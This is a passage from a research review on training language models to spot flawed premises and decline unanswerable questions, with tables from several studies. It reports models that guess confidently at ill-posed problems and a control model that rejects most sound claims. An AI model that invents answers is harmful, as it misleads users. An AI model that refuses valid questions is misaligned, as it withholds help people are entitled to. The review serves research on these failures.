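The strongest figures for a real improvement come from Yin (2026), *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*. The task was to judge whether evidence supported a causal claim. The flawed claims had statistical defects such as survivorship bias (drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be counted). The prompts told the model to act on an analysis without asking it to look for problems.

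Yin trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, first on example replies and then by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for rejecting sound claims. A control model had the same training, but with claims and answers mismatched. Yin also tested a model of the same size that had learned general reasoning from another model's replies.

| Model | Flawed claims correctly rejected | Sound claims rejected |
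|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained on correct pairs | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on mismatched pairs | 5% | 91.1% |

The trained model named the specific defect in each of the 40 flawed claims, so it was not giving a standard refusal. It also rejected fewer sound claims than before, so it had not just lowered its threshold for objecting. The control model, trained on answers that had no connection to the claims, learned to object to almost everything, usually without identifying the real problem.

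It is less clear how far this ability extends. Of the 281 sound claims, 276 came from the same source as the training data, and only five were held out. The model accepted all five, but five claims are too few to rule out that it would reject a quarter of such claims. The flawed claims had familiar statistical defects, so the main test does not show whether the model would notice a false historical premise or a missing number in a maths problem.

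The grading is another weakness. Models graded all the replies, and Yin did not record which models gave the main ratings. The 1.1% figure comes from an automatic judge that was unreliable elsewhere. It marked 56.2% of the control model's rejections of flawed claims as correct, compared with 5% in the more careful ratings. A recheck of 18 of the trained model's replies to sound claims found at most one false rejection.

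The reward may have added nothing, because the model already rejected every flawed claim after training on the examples. It almost never checked numbers or calculations before or after training, so it seems to have learned to recognize the defects rather than a procedure for finding them.

### Unanswerable mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested a similar idea on problems with checkable answers. They trained four open models on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". After this training, the models almost stopped declining unanswerable problems.

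The reward makes this easy to understand. Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem if it is sound, and a chance q that the problem is unanswerable. If "I don't know" earns 1 on unanswerable problems, the expected rewards are

answering: (1 − q)p

declining: q

When training contains only sound problems, the chance q that a problem is unanswerable is 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets more reward on average than declining. If some problems are unanswerable, a model that would solve the sound version 70% of the time should decline once q is above about 41%.

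Shi and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini remove a necessary fact, make a condition vague or introduce some other flaw. In one problem, a particular set of numbers became "some positive integers". The researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the problems in it to be unanswerable. The table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

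| Model | New problems of the same kind | School maths problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The first number in each cell is for training on sound problems only, and the second is for training that included unanswerable ones. The three larger models learned to decline unanswerable problems, and this carried over from competition mathematics to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy fell by no more than 5 percentage points on most tests of sound mathematics and by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems, so the models were not simply declining every mathematics problem.

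The result for factual questions is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues took these questions from SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions Wagner could largely separate by vocabulary, and used only the unanswerable ones. A model trained entirely on mathematics might decline any factual question that looked unfamiliar, and it would still score well on this test. Testing it on SelfAware's answerable questions would show whether it declines those too.

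Every training question also ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, so the models practised declining only when the prompt offered that option. The results do not show whether they would decline as often without the instruction.

### How training for reasoning can weaken rejection

Training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer impossible questions, even though it generally makes them better at hard ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included false premises, missing details and questions with unknown answers. Training for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average. This ability declined even in mathematics and science, which the training covers most directly. Larger models were little better than smaller ones, and a carefully written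 prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied how reasoning models respond to such questions by removing a necessary number from 582 school maths problems. In one problem, a runner does 60-metre sprints three times a week, but the number of sprints per session is missing. The table shows how often five models pointed out the missing information and declined to answer, and the length of their replies in tokens.

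| Model | Declined when a number was missing | Length, number missing | Length, sound problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.8% | 131 | 148 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The last three are reasoning models, and all of them wrote much more when a number was missing. They often noticed the gap early but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user might have meant. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

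The rewards in the mathematics experiment may explain this. If every training problem has an answer, a model gets more reward for trying another interpretation of a problem that appears flawed than for stopping. Doing this also helps on hard problems with no flaw, where the first attempt often fails.

Fan and colleagues found that training a model on a reasoning model's replies also passes on this overlong reasoning. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies declined 24.6% of the problems with missing numbers, while the ordinary assistant version declined 44.0%. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Yin's results from October 2026 are consistent with this. The general reasoning model in that study had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, and it did worse than the ordinary assistant on both flawed and sound claims, but it dates from early 2025.

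Training for reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 declined slightly more of the incomplete problems than the non-reasoning models in the table. More recent models do much better on some tests, such as the impossible engineering problems, but their developers have not published enough about the training to show why.

### Which training data led to which result

The experiments used different models and tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. Their training data can still be compared by the cues a model could have used to decide when to reject a question.

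| Training data | What could predict rejection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False inventions, few true ones | Wording | The model denied true inventions |
| Flawed cancer questions, sound science questions | Subject | The model rejected every sound cancer question |
| Mismatched claims and answers | Nothing in the claim | The model rejected 91.1% of sound claims |
| Sound and flawed questions from one forum | Mainly the truth of the premise | The model corrected no more false premises |
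| Sound and unanswerable mathematics | Missing or conflicting information | Larger models declined new problems and kept most of their accuracy |
| The same question with valid and invalid images | The image | Declining spread to new fields, with more false rejections |

When a question's wording or subject was enough to predict rejection in the training data, the models relied on it. Tülu 3 provides the most direct evidence, because the researchers changed the data and the model's behavior changed too. Adding sound questions helps only if they resemble the flawed ones. In the FalseQA experiment, training on sound science questions made the model less likely to wrongly reject other science questions, but not sound questions about cancer.

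A model may not learn to spot the flaw even when the easy cue is removed, as the forum questions show. It also needs to know the relevant facts or be able to work out what is missing. This may be why training on unanswerable mathematics problems worked better. Each problem contained everything needed to find the flaw, and the larger models already had some skill in mathematics. With the same training, the smallest model barely learned to decline.

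The image experiment suggests that models trained to reject flawed questions can do so more easily on a new subject than with a new kind of flaw. This resembles the finding that some models store a fact and its reverse separately, since in both cases a model mostly learns what it has practised. Developers may therefore need training examples of many kinds of flaw, each with closely matched sound questions.

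None of these experiments fully tests whether training to question premises carries over to new kinds of flaw. Researchers could train a model on several kinds of flaw, leave out another, and then test it on matched pairs of questions, one with the missing kind of flaw and one sound. The prompt should not mention that a question might be flawed. If the training made the model reject more of the flawed questions and no more of the sound ones, the model would have learned more than a separate habit for each kind of flaw.
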